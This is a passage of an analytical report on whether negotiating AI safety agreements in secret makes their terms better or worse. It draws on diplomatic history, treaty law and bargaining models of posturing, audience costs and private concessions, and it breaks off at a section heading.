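# Does negotiating AI safety agreements in secret help or hurt their content?

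## What can be secret in a negotiation, and what counts as a better agreement?

Governments and technology companies have begun to negotiate agreements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and they must decide how much of the bargaining outsiders may see. In a closed-door negotiation, outsiders see at most the final text, not the offers and arguments that led to it. In an open-door negotiation, they can follow positions, drafts or debates while there is still time to change them. Some AI negotiations have stayed closed even after they ended. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the US government completed a voluntary framework for evaluating new models in August 2026 and declined to publish it. This report examines whether secrecy makes the terms of such agreements better or worse.

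The dispute is much older than AI. In January 1918, US President Woodrow Wilson gave Congress his Fourteen Points, his terms for a lasting peace after the First World War. The first was "Open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Wilson wanted both the finished agreements and the talks that produced them to be open. He was reacting to the secret treaties of the period. Deeks writes in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* that states had used these treaties to hide expansionist ambitions, and that this lengthened the war.

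Wilson soon softened the second demand. In his January speech, he wanted the peace talks to be "absolutely open" (*President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points*, 1918). By June he was telling the Senate that negotiators should work without undue publicity and that governments should publish treaties once complete, according to *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a short cable in the Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper.

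Harold Nicolson, a former British diplomat, turned that fallback into a doctrine. The word "diplomacy", argued Nicolson (1935), in *Modern Diplomacy and British Public Opinion*, muddles two activities: "negotiation must always be secret and policy should never be secret". On his scheme no treaty could commit the British people to losing life or property unless the government had published it and their representatives had had a chance to debate it and vote. Professionals would do the bargaining in private. He later gave his reasons in remarks that appeared in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Foreign Policy* (1939). Open talks rouse public passions and leave little chance of agreement, while secret diplomacy may commit a country to promises that it will refuse to honor. Even a golf club's committee, he added, does not tell all the members exactly why it blackballed a candidate. (The candidate might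 see the matter differently.)

Nicolson's worry about open talks is close to what later writers call posturing, which means taking a harder line than one would in private, to look loyal or skilled to an audience. Wilson's side worries more about capture, where rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Clemens (2011) defends Wilson's view in *History Shows Us That Open Diplomacy Is Best*, pointing out that the United States and its partners planned the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after 1945, in full public view. The plan is a good example of what openness permits, but an easy case for it, since the plan mainly involved one country giving money to others.

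### Five things negotiators can hide

Wilson and Nicolson divided the question into two parts. A finer division is more useful for AI agreements, because "secret" can describe at least five things, and hiding each one excludes different people.

**The existence of talks can be secret.** A back channel is a secret line of talks that runs beside, or in place of, the official delegations. It can hide talks from the public, the legislature, other states and even the government's own diplomats. Leaders might want this because, as Nicolson complained, meetings between statesmen bring publicity and therefore public expectation.

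**The parties' positions.** More often, everybody knows about the talks, and only the demands, offers and concessions are secret. US trade policy is a well-developed example. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, describes its three phases. Congress first openly debates and passes a law listing the negotiating objectives. The talks themselves are mostly private. The government then publishes the final text, and Congress votes on it without amendments. This is nearly Nicolson's scheme, except that some outsiders with an interest in the result can read confidential material during the closed phase. They are roughly 700 members of advisory committees, drawn from the private sector and nongovernmental organizations, who hold security clearances. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American labor unions, objects that this access favors the preferences of elites.

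Negotiators can keep drafts secret. A draft has actual wording, while a position is a general aim, so someone who reads a draft can ask for a different threshold or one more exemption. That makes drafts especially valuable to companies, which may care more about keeping them from rivals than from voters. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules in the White House framework, while open-source developers, who release their models for others to use and modify, had largely missed the preview.

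The final text of an agreement can be secret. The people shut out may then include legislators who would otherwise have to approve the deal, other states whose interests it affects, and firms that must guess what the rules are. The secrecy can also be partial. Deeks describes how Britain and France put some of an agreement in a public document and the rest in secret "technical" ones. Someone who reads the public part may not know that anything is missing.

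Even when an agreement is fully public, the parties can hide how they carry it out, including who has joined, what inspectors found, and whether anyone paid a penalty. Under the law of treaties, they can also settle the interpretation of a public treaty in an unpublished document, and whoever interprets the treaty must take that document into account (Azaria, *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States*). With AI, the hidden details may be commercial. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's refusal to release messages that named the "trusted partners" cleared to use a new model early, a list that would interest rival firms as much as the public.

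Hiding the existence of talks also hides the positions and drafts. Otherwise, the five can be secret or public in almost any combination, so a government could publish every draft and later withhold the inspection reports.

### The duty to register treaties

International law has a general rule about only one of the five, the final text. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which then publishes it. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat*, the purpose is publicity. The rule continues Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and *Analysis of the Terms “Treaty” and “International Agreement” for Purposes of Registration* traces that article to the hope of a new era of open diplomacy. Wilson's first demand therefore became law in some form, but his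 second did not. States register a treaty after it enters into force, so Article 102 doesn't let outsiders see the talks or object beforehand. Their chance to object depends on ratification, the domestic approval an agreement needs before it becomes binding.

The penalty for ignoring the rule is light. A state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice, but the treaty remains valid, as the Court confirmed in 1994 in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. Azaria adds that a state injured by a breach can still lawfully retaliate by suspending its own obligations, or go to a tribunal outside the UN system, though a lawsuit may expose the secret. In theory the UN could expel a persistent offender, but nobody has seriously considered it, according to *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations*. Unsurprisingly,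 secret treaties have persisted even in liberal democracies, as Donaldson finds in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, a history of the publication rule over the past century.

Governments can also legally avoid the duty to register treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. If two governments write down what they intend to do but don't make it legally binding, the document is not a treaty and they don't have to register it.

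The Court decides whether a document is binding by looking at its terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up, not just its title. In 1978 Greece relied on a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers, but the Court held that the communiqué was not an agreement giving it jurisdiction. In 2017 the Court treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty, partly because one clause brought it into force on signature. Government lawyers know this, and Deeks describes them deliberately drafting texts whose legal status is hard to determine.

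Deeks offers some evidence that secret agreements need not be bad ones. She finds that most of the secret agreements since 1945 that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter's rules on force and human rights. She credits this partly to fear of leaks and partly to the lawyers involved, who are in the habit of following the law. Exceptions include the 1956 Protocol of Sèvres, which facilitated an Israeli attack on Egypt. The finding deserves some caution because it rests on agreements that became known, many of them American, and the parties to the worst ones have the most reason to keep them secret. Legality also doesn't show that an agreement is good, since two governments that agree to do nothing about a danger have usually broken no law.

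### Four tests of content

A better measure has to look at an agreement's content, meaning what it requires. Four tests cover most of what people argue about.

The first is strictness, or how far the agreement makes the parties do what they would not otherwise have done. A promise to continue existing practice scores close to zero.

The second is coverage, meaning whom and what the agreement binds. The White House framework would reportedly exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption saves trouble if those models are harmless, but if they are dangerous, even the strictest rule for everyone else will miss them.

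Verification is how each party checks that the others comply. It is a separate test because negotiators can write a strict rule that nobody can police.

The last test is how an agreement distributes costs and harm. Safety testing and product delays cost money, and a requirement that a large company hardly notices could put a small competitor out of business. Somebody also suffers if the tests miss a fault, and if the rules are too loose, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the negotiations.

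An agreement can do well on one test and badly on another. The Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which dozens of states renounced war, had wide coverage and severe wording, but Nicolson called it a blank cheque because the parties had exchanged nothing definite. He preferred a small treaty that people believed the parties would carry out to a vast one that they did not. He blamed democratic diplomacy, saying its treaties were so vague and full of "uplift" that nobody believed in them, whereas the old diplomacy had traded one concrete thing for another. If he was right, public involvement makes agreements less strict. But he offered only a few examples, and Sir Francis Lindley, speaking from the floor after the 1935 address, blamed the weakness on treaties that ran ahead of public opinion, which is a fault of ambition more than of openness.

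The four tests leave out legitimacy, the acceptance of an agreement as rightfully made, because people can accept a weak agreement or reject a strong one over how it was negotiated.

### Comparing a weak deal with no deal

Talks can also fail. The Cato commentary's main defense of closed trade talks is that negotiators might never put together a full agreement if opponents could attack each point while they were still discussing it. Comparing only the signed agreements misses this effect, because failed talks leave no signed text to examine.

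A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that talks end in agreement, *v* the value of the agreement's content, and *n* the value of whatever happens without one. The expected result is then

*n* + *p*(*v* − *n*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that open talks have a 30% chance of producing an agreement worth 10, and closed talks have a 60% chance of producing one worth 6. If failure is worth nothing, closed talks have the higher expected value, 3.6 compared with 3. But if failure is worth 3, perhaps because a legislature would pass its own law, open talks have the higher expected value, 5.1 compared with 4.8. The two are equal when failure is worth 2. So even if we knew how much secrecy raises the chance of agreement and weakens the terms, we would still need to know what would happen without an agreement to judge which approach is better.

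A weak deal can even be worse than none (*v* is below *n*), for instance because it heads off a stricter law or persuades people that someone has dealt with the danger. The Cato commentary rules this out too quickly. It argues that a final agreement must bring each country more benefits than costs, since otherwise the talks would never conclude. But finishing the talks proves only that the negotiators preferred the deal to walking away, and whether they were serving the whole country is in dispute.

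Real cases are also hard to compare because of selection effects, since negotiators may choose secrecy for cases that were different from the start. If they use it mainly for the hardest disputes, closed talks will look worse than they are.

### Three kinds of agreement on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There are three kinds of agreements about the risks of these models, and they differ in who can observe the negotiations.

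Some AI safety negotiations are between governments. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, had reported that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and that export controls on chips stayed out of the talks. The public therefore knew that the talks existed and what one side had first proposed. Article 102 would apply to the result only if the two governments made it a binding agreement.

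Other agreements are between a government and companies, like the White House framework. Because companies are not states, these agreements are not treaties, and treaty law doesn't require anyone to publish them. They may also never come before a legislature. The companies negotiating them are the ones whose conduct is at issue, so the risk of capture is more direct than in talks between states.

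Companies can also agree with each other to run the same safety tests, to warn one another of dangerous behavior in their models, or to delay a release if their rivals do too. Even governments may not see the terms of these agreements. Without reading them, it would be hard to tell whether competitors who agree to delay a product are protecting the public or their profits.

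## Why might an audience make negotiators less willing to compromise?

Nicolson thought open talks rouse public passions and so leave little chance of agreement. In more recent theories, even a calm and sensible public gives negotiators a reason to posture, because it can judge them only by what it sees.

In 2011, President Barack Obama and John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried to agree in private on a "grand bargain" to rewrite the tax code, rein in the cost of entitlement programs and cut the deficit. Parts of the deal leaked, both sides grew wary of their supporters finding out what they would concede, and the talks failed. Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong, who describe the talks in the Social Science Research Council's *Closed-Door Compromise*, think the leaks undermined the deal, although it might have failed anyway.

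### Showing loyalty

The political scientist David Stasavage built a formal model of the problem in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), meant to cover bargaining within and between countries. Its key assumption is that constituents can't be sure the representative who bargains for them shares their aims.

When a representative makes a concession, it may have been the only way to keep the other side from walking out, or the representative may never have cared much about the demand. Constituents usually know too little about the other side to tell which. A tough demand is more reassuring, because a representative who secretly prefers the other side's terms has less reason to hold out against them.

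To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all representatives are loyal, and that loyal ones make a tough demand 80% of the time and disloyal ones 20% of the time. Constituents should then put the chance that a representative is loyal at 80% after a tough demand and 20% after a soft one. A loyal representative who concedes for a good reason will therefore look disloyal.

Representatives can work this out too. Loyal ones start to insist even when they ought to concede, and disloyal ones insist in order to blend in. If everybody insists, constituents learn nothing from a tough demand, and their estimate goes back to 50%. But nobody can safely stop insisting, since constituents may still take a concession as a sign of disloyalty, so more talks fail.

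This argument depends on constituents being unsure about their representative, and on the representative needing their good opinion. An official with a long record as a hardliner has little need to prove their toughness. If the other side would accept a tough demand, insisting on it is good bargaining. Negotiating in public raises the risk of breakdown only when insisting might drive the other side away.

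Negotiating in private removes much of the temptation to refuse compromise, because constituents see only the final text and can't tell who conceded what. For the same reason, it makes a disloyal representative harder to catch. Stasavage draws four hypotheses from his model about the relative benefits of open and closed bargaining and which actors will prefer each. By this reasoning, constituents lose less from private negotiations the better they know and trust their representative.

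Stasavage finds support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over whether national parliaments should debate in public, and in a more recent dispute over opening up the Council of Ministers, where ministers from EU member governments make law. Such disputes are good evidence of who wanted publicity and why, but weaker evidence of how much an audience changes the bargaining.

Politicians seem to expect an audience to make compromise less likely. At the 2017 meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong ran a survey experiment with 208 legislators and 141 staff members. Participants read about a spending dispute in which opponents from the other party invited a legislator to meet and work out a compromise. In one version, the local paper would attend and report the proposals and counterproposals. In the other, the press would stay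 outside and report only the final outcome. The legislators thought a compromise was less likely at the public meeting. This is a prediction, since no one negotiated in the experiment, but it comes from people who negotiate as part of their job.

The same researchers had found earlier that nearly a quarter of state legislators vote against compromises that would move policy toward their own preferred position. Legislators who feared punishment from voters, especially in primary elections, were more likely to do so.

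But the legislators in the experiment also thought politicians were more likely to turn up to the public meeting than the private one. The researchers suggest that politicians don't want voters to think they are secretive. If the legislators are right, privacy could make compromise more likely once people are in the room but less likely overall. For example, if privacy raised the chance of a compromise at a meeting from 40% to 50% but cut the chance of the meeting happening from 90% to 70%, the overall chance of a compromise would fall from 36% to 35%.

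### Showing skill

A negotiator whose loyalty nobody doubts may still want to appear skilled. John Fingleton and Michael Raith study this motive in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, two agents bargain on behalf of two principals, who don't know how skilled their agents are. A skilled agent can judge what the other side would accept.

Someone buying a house might hire an agent to bargain with the seller. A skilled agent can tell when the seller is desperate, and bids low only then. An unskilled agent can't tell, but knows that a low bid looks shrewd. If the client watches every offer, the unskilled agent has a reason to bid low too often, including to sellers who will refuse. Bidding low for show gains the agent little if the client sees only the final price. Fingleton and Raith conclude that bargaining in front of the client makes delay or disagreement more likely, and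 that closed-door bargaining is therefore more efficient.

Here the posturing comes from less skilled agents imitating more skilled ones. An audience would therefore do the most harm where many negotiators are unskilled and few of the people watching can tell. Talks about the safety testing of AI models might fit that description quite well. Few voters or shareholders could judge whether a change to a testing threshold was a wise concession, but anyone can see who refused to compromise.

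### Using the audience as a weapon

An audience can also intervene in the talks. *Open- versus Closed-Door Negotiations* (Perry and Samuelson, 1994) models a negotiation in which one of the two negotiators represents a constituency. With closed doors, the constituents vote on the final agreement, as in ratification. With open doors, they can also end the talks early, after seeing one side make an offer and the other reject it.

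When a company bargains with a union whose members can call off the talks, it risks losing the deal if it rejects an offer. If the members let the talks continue, the company presumably learns that they are keen on a deal, which makes rejection more attractive. But Perry and Samuelson show that in their model the fear of termination outweighs the benefit of learning this. The company therefore becomes less likely to reject offers, and the union's negotiator, knowing this, asks for more.

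The union's negotiator bargains harder here, but not for show, and the members may well get better terms because the company is afraid of them. All these models find in some form that negotiators are more aggressive when talks are open, but whether that is bad for the public depends partly on whether the aggression works on the other side. The union model's result might apply to a government bargaining with an AI company, if voters could force the government to abandon the talks. It applies less well to two governments that each face a watchful public, because only one side in the model has constituents.

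Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar's *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005) models talks in which negotiators on both sides can announce beforehand what they will insist on. Going back on the announcement carries an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. The announcement is useful because the other side knows that retreat would harm the leader and may give way.

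Each negotiator therefore gains by making a public demand, whatever the other one does. If backing down would hurt both about equally, both make demands too high for any one deal to satisfy, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Secret talks can prevent it because the negotiators have no audience to make a public demand to.

Another political scientist, J. Samuel Barkin, argues that the terms of existing treaties can give politicians something specific to posture about. For example, few voters have a view about the right number of inspections. But once a treaty specifies a number, politicians can promise to defend it, and their opponents can call any departure from it surrender. If Barkin is right, renegotiating an agreement in public could be harder than negotiating the original.

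### A worked example

A simple game shows how these factors interact and how much the result depends on the numbers. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 10, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each side's negotiator can accommodate the other or insist on more. Insisting wins a bigger share if the other side accommodates, but it makes a deal less likely.

| What the negotiators do | Chance of a deal | Split if there is a deal | Expected value |
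|---|---|---|---|
| Both accommodate | 90% | 5 and 5 | 4.5 each |
| One insists | 70% | 6 and 4 | 4.2 for the one who insists, 2.8 for the other |
| Both insist | 50% | 5 and 5 | 2.5 each |

In private, accommodating is always better than insisting, by 0.3. It is worth 4.5 against an accommodating opponent, compared with 4.2 for insisting, and 2.8 against an insistent one, compared with 2.5.

Now suppose an audience is watching, and each negotiator earns a reputation for toughness by insisting. Once that reputation is worth more than 0.3, a fairly small personal reward, insisting becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Both negotiators then insist, and the expected value to each public falls by almost half, from 4.5 to 2.5.

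The negotiators may regret this as well. If the reputation is worth 0.5, each gets 3 in total, less than the 4.5 available in private, so both would want someone to make the talks private. Negotiators in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model face the same trap. If the reputation is worth more than 2, the negotiators are better off negotiating openly, and only their publics lose.

So far closed doors look clearly better, because the negotiators have been honest. But a negotiator whom nobody is watching might also sign something bad, for instance because of capture. Let *q* be the chance that an unobserved negotiator signs a deal that is worthless to the public, and assume that openness always prevents this. Closed talks are then worth 4.5(1 − *q*) to the public and open talks are worth 2.5. Closed doors serve the public only while

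4.5(1 − *q*) > 2.5,

which means while *q* is below 4/9, or about 44%.

Under this surprisingly tolerant rule, the public should accept secrecy even if it expects a sell-out in two out of five negotiations. One reason is that posturing does so much damage in this example. If the reputation were worth only 0.2, both sides would keep accommodating in public, open talks would be worth the full 4.5, and any risk of a sell-out would justify holding the talks in public.

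The threshold for *q* also depends on the value of failed talks. If failure is worth 1 to each side and everything else stays the same, closed talks with an honest negotiator are worth 4.6 and open talks with posturing are worth 3. The threshold then falls to about 35%.

If failure is worth 2, breakdown is so tolerable that insisting is the better choice for both sides, even in private. Secrecy then gains the public nothing and still carries the risk of a sell-out. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when failure would be a disaster for both sides and both know it.

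Assuming that openness always prevents a bad deal favors open negotiations, because people can watch a negotiation and still miss a technical exemption. If openness prevented only half of the worthless deals, and failure were again worth nothing, the threshold would rise from 44% to about 62%.

### Changing minds and giving reasons

The negotiators in the worked example know what they want from the start, and the audience affects only how hard they push for it. But people sometimes enter talks without a settled view, or with a mistaken one. Philosophers and political theorists have asked whether an audience makes such people reason better or worse.

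James Madison, who took part in the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, said that if the members had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have felt that consistency required them to stand their ground. In secret, he said, each was "open to the force of argument" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). *Publicity* adds that a public may see hesitation as a lack of commitment, which discourages people from trying out ideas they might later drop.

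The social theorist Jon Elster accepts Madison's point but thinks secrecy also has a drawback. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), he argues that privacy improves whatever discussion takes place but shifts the talks from discussion toward bargaining over interests, because people in private have less need to present a proposal as good for everyone.

In Madison's notes from the Constitutional Convention, Elster finds some exceptionally fine reasoning and some exceptionally hard bargaining. When the delegates argued over how many votes small states should have in the Senate, Gunning Bedford said the small states might find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris answered that the country must be united: "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings.

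Elster's contrasting case is the French Assembly of 1789, which debated in public. Its speakers always appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their own convictions out of fear. Radical delegates insisted on voting by roll call so that people could identify the radicals' opponents and circulate lists of their names in Paris. Elster believes this fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto.

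The two assemblies differed in more than whether they met in public. A delegate who fears a Paris crowd is also under a different kind of pressure from a minister who fears losing an election. And smaller meetings did not save the French proposals. In August 1789 three leading delegates met Jean-Joseph Mounier, who supported the veto and the second chamber, and offered him both in return for other concessions. Mounier refused outright and went on to lose on both. He said that it was wrong to bargain over a matter of principle, but later historians thought he was simply confident of winning.

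The argument for publicity is that it makes people give reasons that others can accept. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two steps. First, an audience will not accept open self-interest, so speakers have to justify their demands by some general principle, whether or not they believe in it. Second, they have to stick to that principle afterwards or look like opportunists. Some may come to believe it, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another.

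An AI company that wants an exemption from safety testing can say in private that testing is expensive and offer something in return. In public, it might argue that heavy rules would crush small developers. Even if it doesn't care about small developers, its critics can then hold it to that argument, and it will find it awkward to support a later rule that suits large companies and hurts small ones.

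Elster's argument relies on the same pressure for consistency that worried Madison. An audience makes it harder for negotiators to abandon a position they have taken, whether it is a good principle that has become inconvenient or a bad position that has been refuted. Which effect matters more probably depends on how much the negotiators still have to learn. If they don't yet understand the danger they are trying to control, it is important that they can change their minds. If they understand it well and are mostly arguing over who should pay, the public gains more from making them give reasons.

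Publicity may not produce good reasons, either. The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in 2004 that speakers in public have to defend their claims and appeal to widely shared interests, which she counts as gains. But she also argued that they are tempted to give "plebiscitary" reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and chosen to please. A negotiator could replace a selfish but well-informed argument with a public-spirited slogan. That would hurt a technical agreement, because a company's self-interested objection to a test may contain the best available information about whether the test works.

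There is also some evidence against the civilizing effect. Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they already appealed to the common good in private, and that making them argue in public risked more talk of self-interest. Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists, who talked about justice in private and more about themselves in public. These findings may not apply to treaty negotiators. A lobbyist in private still has to persuade an official, who may not care about the company's profits, so the official may have the civilizing effect that Elster attributes to the public. Two parties who can trade favors, by contrast, have less need to persuade anyone.

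Elster recommends that constitution-writers combine closed committees with open debates in the full assembly. He thinks the American convention had too little publicity and the French Assembly too much, and that Spain may have come closest to the right balance in 1978. The Spanish drafters kept their committee proceedings secret and let parties propose only individual provisions, not whole constitutions. They also had several issues to trade, including the role of the Church, the autonomy of the provinces and economic policy, which made a broad agreement easier to reach.

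## Can a concession made in private be believed?

Negotiating in private makes it safer to offer a concession, but the other side still has to believe the offer. A government that plans to break a promise can use the same words as one that plans to keep it. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them.

A promise is easier to believe when breaking it would be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 4 by cheating on an agreement and lose 10 if anyone found out. If *d* is the chance of discovery, the government does better to keep its word only while

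10*d* > 4,

which means while the chance of discovery is above 40%. A heavy penalty deters nobody if cheating is invisible, and perfect surveillance is no use if nobody minds.

### The price of going back on a public statement

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader's own public can supply the penalty. In his model of a crisis, either of two leaders can start a war, give way or raise the stakes at any time. Giving way carries a penalty, called an audience cost, which grows the longer the dispute stays in public view. A bluffer will want to get out early, so a leader who stays in as the penalty grows is probably serious. The penalty can also make retreat worse than war for a leader who would not have fought at the start.

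Fearon and most of the people who took up his idea wrote about threats, although Leventoğlu and Tarar extended it to ordinary bargaining. The idea seems to apply to promises too. A president who announces on television that the country will admit inspectors will look foolish turning them away. A private promise has no such backing, because the people who might punish a breach don't know about it.

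But voters who hate a concession may be delighted when their leader goes back on it, so an audience can be relied on to enforce only the promises it likes.

There is also surprisingly little evidence that audiences punish inconsistency at all. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in the crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) they give four reasons:

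- Leaders avoid threats that would commit them, and prefer vague warnings that leave a way out.
- The public cares more about how a policy turns out than about whether the leader's words and deeds match.
- People who worry about national honor do so whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't see a democratic leader's threats in the way the theory requires.

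They found a few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, but there the public was already hawkish.

A defender of Fearon can reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid empty threats, so punishment for them will seldom appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard tried to avoid this selection effect by studying how leaders made their decisions during each crisis. They agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy.

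In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min used more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 to compare what the Soviet Union and East Germany said in public and in private with the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions changed that view far more than either kind of statement, and private statements changed it more than public ones. If audience costs made signals credible, public statements should have had the most effect and private ones the least.

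Katagiri and Min think noise makes public statements hard to interpret. During the Berlin crisis, an American monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin, written for many audiences at once, whereas a private letter has one reader. Katagiri and Min studied only that crisis, and *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment on 1,203 US citizens, found public threats slightly more convincing than private ones. But the Berlin documents record what officials believed during a real confrontation, so they are better evidence than the survey of how governments interpret each other.

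### Yielding out of sight

Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) shows that a private threat can be just as effective as a public one, even if the leader who makes it loses nothing by making it. A public threat may be more credible, but it also makes giving way more humiliating for the leader who receives it, who has a domestic audience too. A private threat is easier to obey, which can make up for its lower credibility.

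Suppose, for example, that defying a genuine threat would do a leader 10 units of harm, defying a bluff would do none, and giving way would do 3. If giving way in public adds a humiliation worth 4 more units, the leader will give way publicly only when the threat is more than 70% likely to be genuine. In private, the leader will give way once that likelihood passes 30%. Secrecy can therefore help two sides avoid a war even though it makes their words less informative.

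A state may also risk something by what it says in private. Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, not just their dealings on the issue in dispute, so a state that doesn't much care about the issue has a reason not to make one. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* he cites fellow political scientist Anne Sartori's point that states need a reputation for meaning what they say. Both risks depend on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again.

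### Handing the enemy a secret

Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that leaders give secret reassurance to an enemy when they face strong opposition at home. The enemy can then hurt them by revealing the reassurance. The talks might also leak by accident, which the leader cannot control. A concession offered despite these risks is more believable because a leader who didn't want a settlement would have little reason to run them.

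Suppose a leader would lose 10 if a private offer were exposed, and the chance of a leak is 20%, so the expected loss from making the offer is 2. A sincere leader who hopes for a settlement worth 5 will make the offer, but an insincere one who only wants to buy time, worth 1, will not. If the leader had few opponents at home and would lose only 2 from exposure, the expected loss would fall to 0.4. Both kinds of leader would then make the offer, so it would not show whether a leader was sincere. On this theory, private concessions are most believable when they would infuriate the leader's own supporters.

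One of Yarhi-Milo's two cases is President Richard Nixon's reassurance of China over Taiwan in 1972. At the time, the United States recognized the government on Taiwan, but Nixon wanted a relationship with the communist government in Beijing. He certainly faced political risk at home. In October 1971 he sent Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to tell Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, that the American defense commitment stood, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Ten days after Reagan's visit, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger was in Beijing. A later column, *Nixon, Mao and “Domestic Opposition” to Taiwan Policy* (2023), describes Nixon as giving secret assurances, through Kissinger, that he meant to abandon Taiwan.

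The Americans were open with the Chinese about this gap. Kissinger told Premier Zhou Enlai, "Let me separate what we can say and what our policy is," according to New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge That Led to the Dangerous Standoff Over Taiwan Today*. The public statement that ended Nixon's visit in February 1972 was much more guarded. In it, the United States noted that Chinese on both sides of the strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it "does not challenge that position", as quoted by Defense Priorities, a think tank.

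Nixon also expected leaks. A few days after Reagan's trip, his taping system recorded him telling Kissinger that "everything always comes out!" and that he didn't think they could have a secret deal if they had "sold out Taiwan". This fits Yarhi-Milo's theory, since Nixon knew he was taking a risk. It also suggests that the risk limited what he was willing to promise, so the danger of exposure may make private concessions smaller as well as more believable.

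Beijing had other reasons to trust Nixon. His visit was very public, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, has documented that the Americans secretly briefed the Chinese on the Soviet forces facing them. Those briefings were useful to Beijing regardless of what they revealed about Nixon's sincerity. The Chinese threat of exposure was also weaker than it looks, because Zhou feared attacks from his own hardliners for talking to the Americans, and publishing the secret would have wrecked a relationship that Beijing wanted.

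The risk of exposure doesn't explain why the promise lasted, either. Nixon's resignation in 1974 ended any hold Beijing had over him. Jimmy Carter later learned of the "secret pledge" from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had gone through more than a thousand pages of transcripts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China on Taiwan?* describes how Carter sent Brzezinski to Beijing in May 1978 to say that the United States would honor the pledge. Carter cut relations with Taiwan's government seven months later. Carrying out the pledge had taken nearly seven years and depended on a president who had not made it.

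The talks also did badly at addressing who would be harmed. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker writes that Nixon and Kissinger used secrecy to hide the damage to Taiwan, and involved as few as possible of the staff who might have analyzed the policy.

Yarhi-Milo's other case is the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) that produced the Oslo Accord of 1993. Exposure was a real danger there too, but perhaps less of one than it seemed. *Making Peace with the PLO*, David Makovsky's history of the talks, reports that a pollster had told Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin that the public would support a deal. If Rabin believed the poll, the talks were less of a gamble and so, on Yarhi-Milo's theory, a weaker sign of good faith. (The poll did not measure the danger from extremists, one of whom killed him in 1995.)

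Sumeyye Kaya Uyar tested the theory on more than two cases in *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations* (2025). She objects that a government risks little by negotiating in secret if it can deny that the talks took place. Talks are much harder to deny if the government sends a minister rather than a junior official. Her data cover secret contacts between democratic governments and 56 armed groups from 1970 to 2015. When senior representatives took part, the groups carried out about 18% fewer terrorist attacks, or 22% fewer after she controlled for more of the other influences on violence.

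This supports the idea that the risk of exposure makes private talks credible, but doesn't prove it. Kaya Uyar controls for the previous year's attacks, but governments may also send ministers when they can see that a group is ready to stop. A minister can make decisions on the spot, which might reassure a rebel leader more than the minister's risk of embarrassment does. The comparison also seems to group years of low-level talks with years of no talks, so it provides little evidence on whether junior envoys help.

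### The legislature at the second table

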